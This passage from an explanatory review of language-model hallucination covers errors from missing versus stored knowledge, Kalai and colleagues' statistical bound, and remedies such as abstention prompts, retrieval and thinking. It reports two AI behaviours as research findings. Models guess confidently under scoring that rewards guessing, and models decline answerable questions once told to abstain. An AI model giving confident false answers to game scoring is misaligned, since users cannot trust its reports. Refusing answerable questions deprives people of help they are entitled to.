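A model's share of errors from missing knowledge also depends on how often people ask about obscure subjects. In Cheang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, unassociated errors made up 94% of all answers about the least popular people and 34% of those about the most popular. Errors of both kinds made up 95% and 48%. If a fraction q of questions concern popular people and the rest concern obscure ones, the unassociated share of errors is

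(34q + 94(1 − q)) / (48q + 95(1 − q))

With 80% popular questions, this is 46.0/57.4, or 80%. With 95% popular questions, it is 73%.

Gemini-3-Pro with thinking had not encoded 5.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 0.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Adding the facts it had encoded but failed to recall brings its total failure rates to about 21% and 5%, respectively.

| Questions about popular subjects (%) | Llama-3-8B: unassociated errors (% of errors) | Gemini-3-Pro: facts not encoded (% of failures) |
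|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 26 |
| 80 | 80 | 19 |
| 95 | 73 | 14 |
| 100 | 71 | 11 |

In both models, the share falls as users ask more about popular subjects, though the studies define "popular" differently and the calculation leaves out subjects of medium popularity. Cheang and colleagues similarly warn that associated errors may be common in practice if people mostly ask about well-known subjects.

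Most of the gap between the two studies must come from differences in the models, the tests and the kinds of facts, rather than from the mix of popular and obscure subjects. If every question were about a popular person, 71% of Llama's errors would still be unassociated. Only about a quarter of Gemini's failures would come from facts it had not encoded, even if every question were about an obscure subject.

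### Why models answer when they lack the fact

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. If the model had never learned the date, that would explain why it couldn't give the right one, but not why it answered. The paper traces such answers to the statistics of training and to the way developers test models.

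During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. Suppose that text contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. If the model imitates its source well, about 20% of its own birthday statements will also concern such people. It can't infer their birthdays from the rest of the text, so nearly all of those statements will be wrong.

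By this reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this lower bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper extends the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The newer proof starts from the idea that a model which generates only valid statements could also be used to recognise them. It would classify a statement as valid if it gave that statement a high enough probability. Poor classification therefore implies errors in generation:

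error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If a model knows 80% of birthdays perfectly and nothing about the other 20%, it can only guess whether statements about those are valid. It will misclassify half of them, or 10% of all statements, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 0.197 − δ.

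The bound uses the birthdays that appear only once in the text to estimate how many the text leaves out. It does not depend on a model forgetting the ones it has read once. Chang and colleagues' training experiments suggest that a model loses much of what it gains from a single exposure, so the actual error rate could be higher than the bound.

The bound has several limits. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, so the bound applies only to models that imitate their training text reasonably well. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original version also becomes uninformative if the training text is very large compared with the number of possible statements missing from it. Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. In ten trials, for example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

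Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so even a random birthday is worth slightly more than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead cost w points, guessing would pay only when

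p > w / (1 + w)

A one-point penalty for a wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a three-point penalty only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main benchmarks are scored. They doubt that adding a few tests for false answers would be enough while most tests still reward guessing. For example, a newer version of Claude Opus apparently lost points on Li's test of rare facts for refusing more often.

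### How often models admit ignorance

Kim and colleagues measured what happens when a prompt invites a model to admit uncertainty. They repeated their test with an additional instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure:

| Type of error (%) | Answer-only instructions | With an invitation to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right in at least one version | 62 | 64 |
| Never right, doubt in at least one version | 2 | 32 |
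| Never right and no doubt in any version | 36 | 4 |

The invitation barely changed how many questions the models could never answer correctly, but it led them to express doubt at least once on nearly nine tenths of those questions. Missing or inaccessible knowledge may explain why they had no right answer, but the instructions strongly affected whether they expressed doubt.

One "I don't know" in any version of a question counted as expressing doubt, so the 32% may include questions that a model answered confidently and falsely in every other version. It is therefore not an abstention rate. The table also doesn't show how often the models expressed doubt about questions they could sometimes answer, since one correct answer put a question in the top row.

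Inviting a model to express doubt can also make it withhold correct answers. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a 50-question test, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small, the models are old by 2026 standards, and many of the questions lacked evidence in the prompt rather than in the model's memory.

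### What each explanation implies for remedies

If the knowledge is absent, a model needs new information or has to decline. If it is present, a different prompt or more computation may be enough. Several studies compared how often a remedy corrected errors that they attributed to each cause:

| Remedy | Study | Corrected when knowledge seemed absent (%) | Corrected when knowledge seemed present (%) |
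|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be accurate | Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | 1–3 | 9–51 |
| Steering hidden states | Simhi and colleagues, 2025 | 5–7 | 13–21 |
| Methods based on uncertainty | Kim and colleagues | 4 | 30 |
| Thinking, in GPT-5-mini | Calderon and colleagues | 19 | 52 |

Every remedy worked better when the model seemed to have the knowledge. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the researchers judged that a model lacked the knowledge when it kept failing a question, and such questions may be harder for other reasons.

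More training data should help most with small models and obscure facts. The strongest models have less to gain on the kind of facts that Wikipedia covers. If Gemini-3-Pro had stored and recalled every fact in its encoding-failure group, its failures with thinking would have fallen only from 12.5% to 10.9% of the facts tested. GPT-5's would have fallen from 16.2% to 12.2%. Kalai and colleagues' argument also suggests that more text won't necessarily reduce the share of facts seen only once, because new text introduces new people. Repeating existing facts in varied wordings could help more. Calderon and colleagues mention adding question-and-answer pairs during pretraining as a way to improve recall.

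Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model, can supply a fact that the model never stored. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that used external knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors they detected in the group where the model was never right and never expressed doubt. The researchers suspect that the added information often lacked the missing fact. They recommend rewording the question a few times before trying retrieval, since rewording takes fewer resources and would correct many errors on its own. Of 91 papers they reviewed, 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, but most of those had never tested whether rewording the question was enough.

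Thinking is most useful for facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues warn that when a model has not encoded a fact, relying on thinking to infer it may encourage false answers. Thinking also takes more computation, so a model would ideally use it only when direct recall is likely to fail.

Cheang and colleagues found that training a model to abstain works best on errors that show little sign of relevant knowledge, although their model also began to decline many questions it had previously answered correctly. If the model has stored the fact, declining prevents a false statement but also gives up a correct answer that the model might have produced if it had thought first or if the question had been reworded.

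To choose between these remedies, a system would need to tell the two causes apart while answering a question, and current methods do this poorly. Simhi and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on hidden states to distinguish correct answers, errors made without the knowledge, and errors made despite having it. On TriviaQA, the classifiers were 60–70% accurate with the snowballing prompt and about 50% accurate with the milder ones, compared with 33% for guessing. Detectors based on uncertainty also missed half of the cases in which Kim and colleagues' models were always wrong and never expressed doubt, even when invited to.
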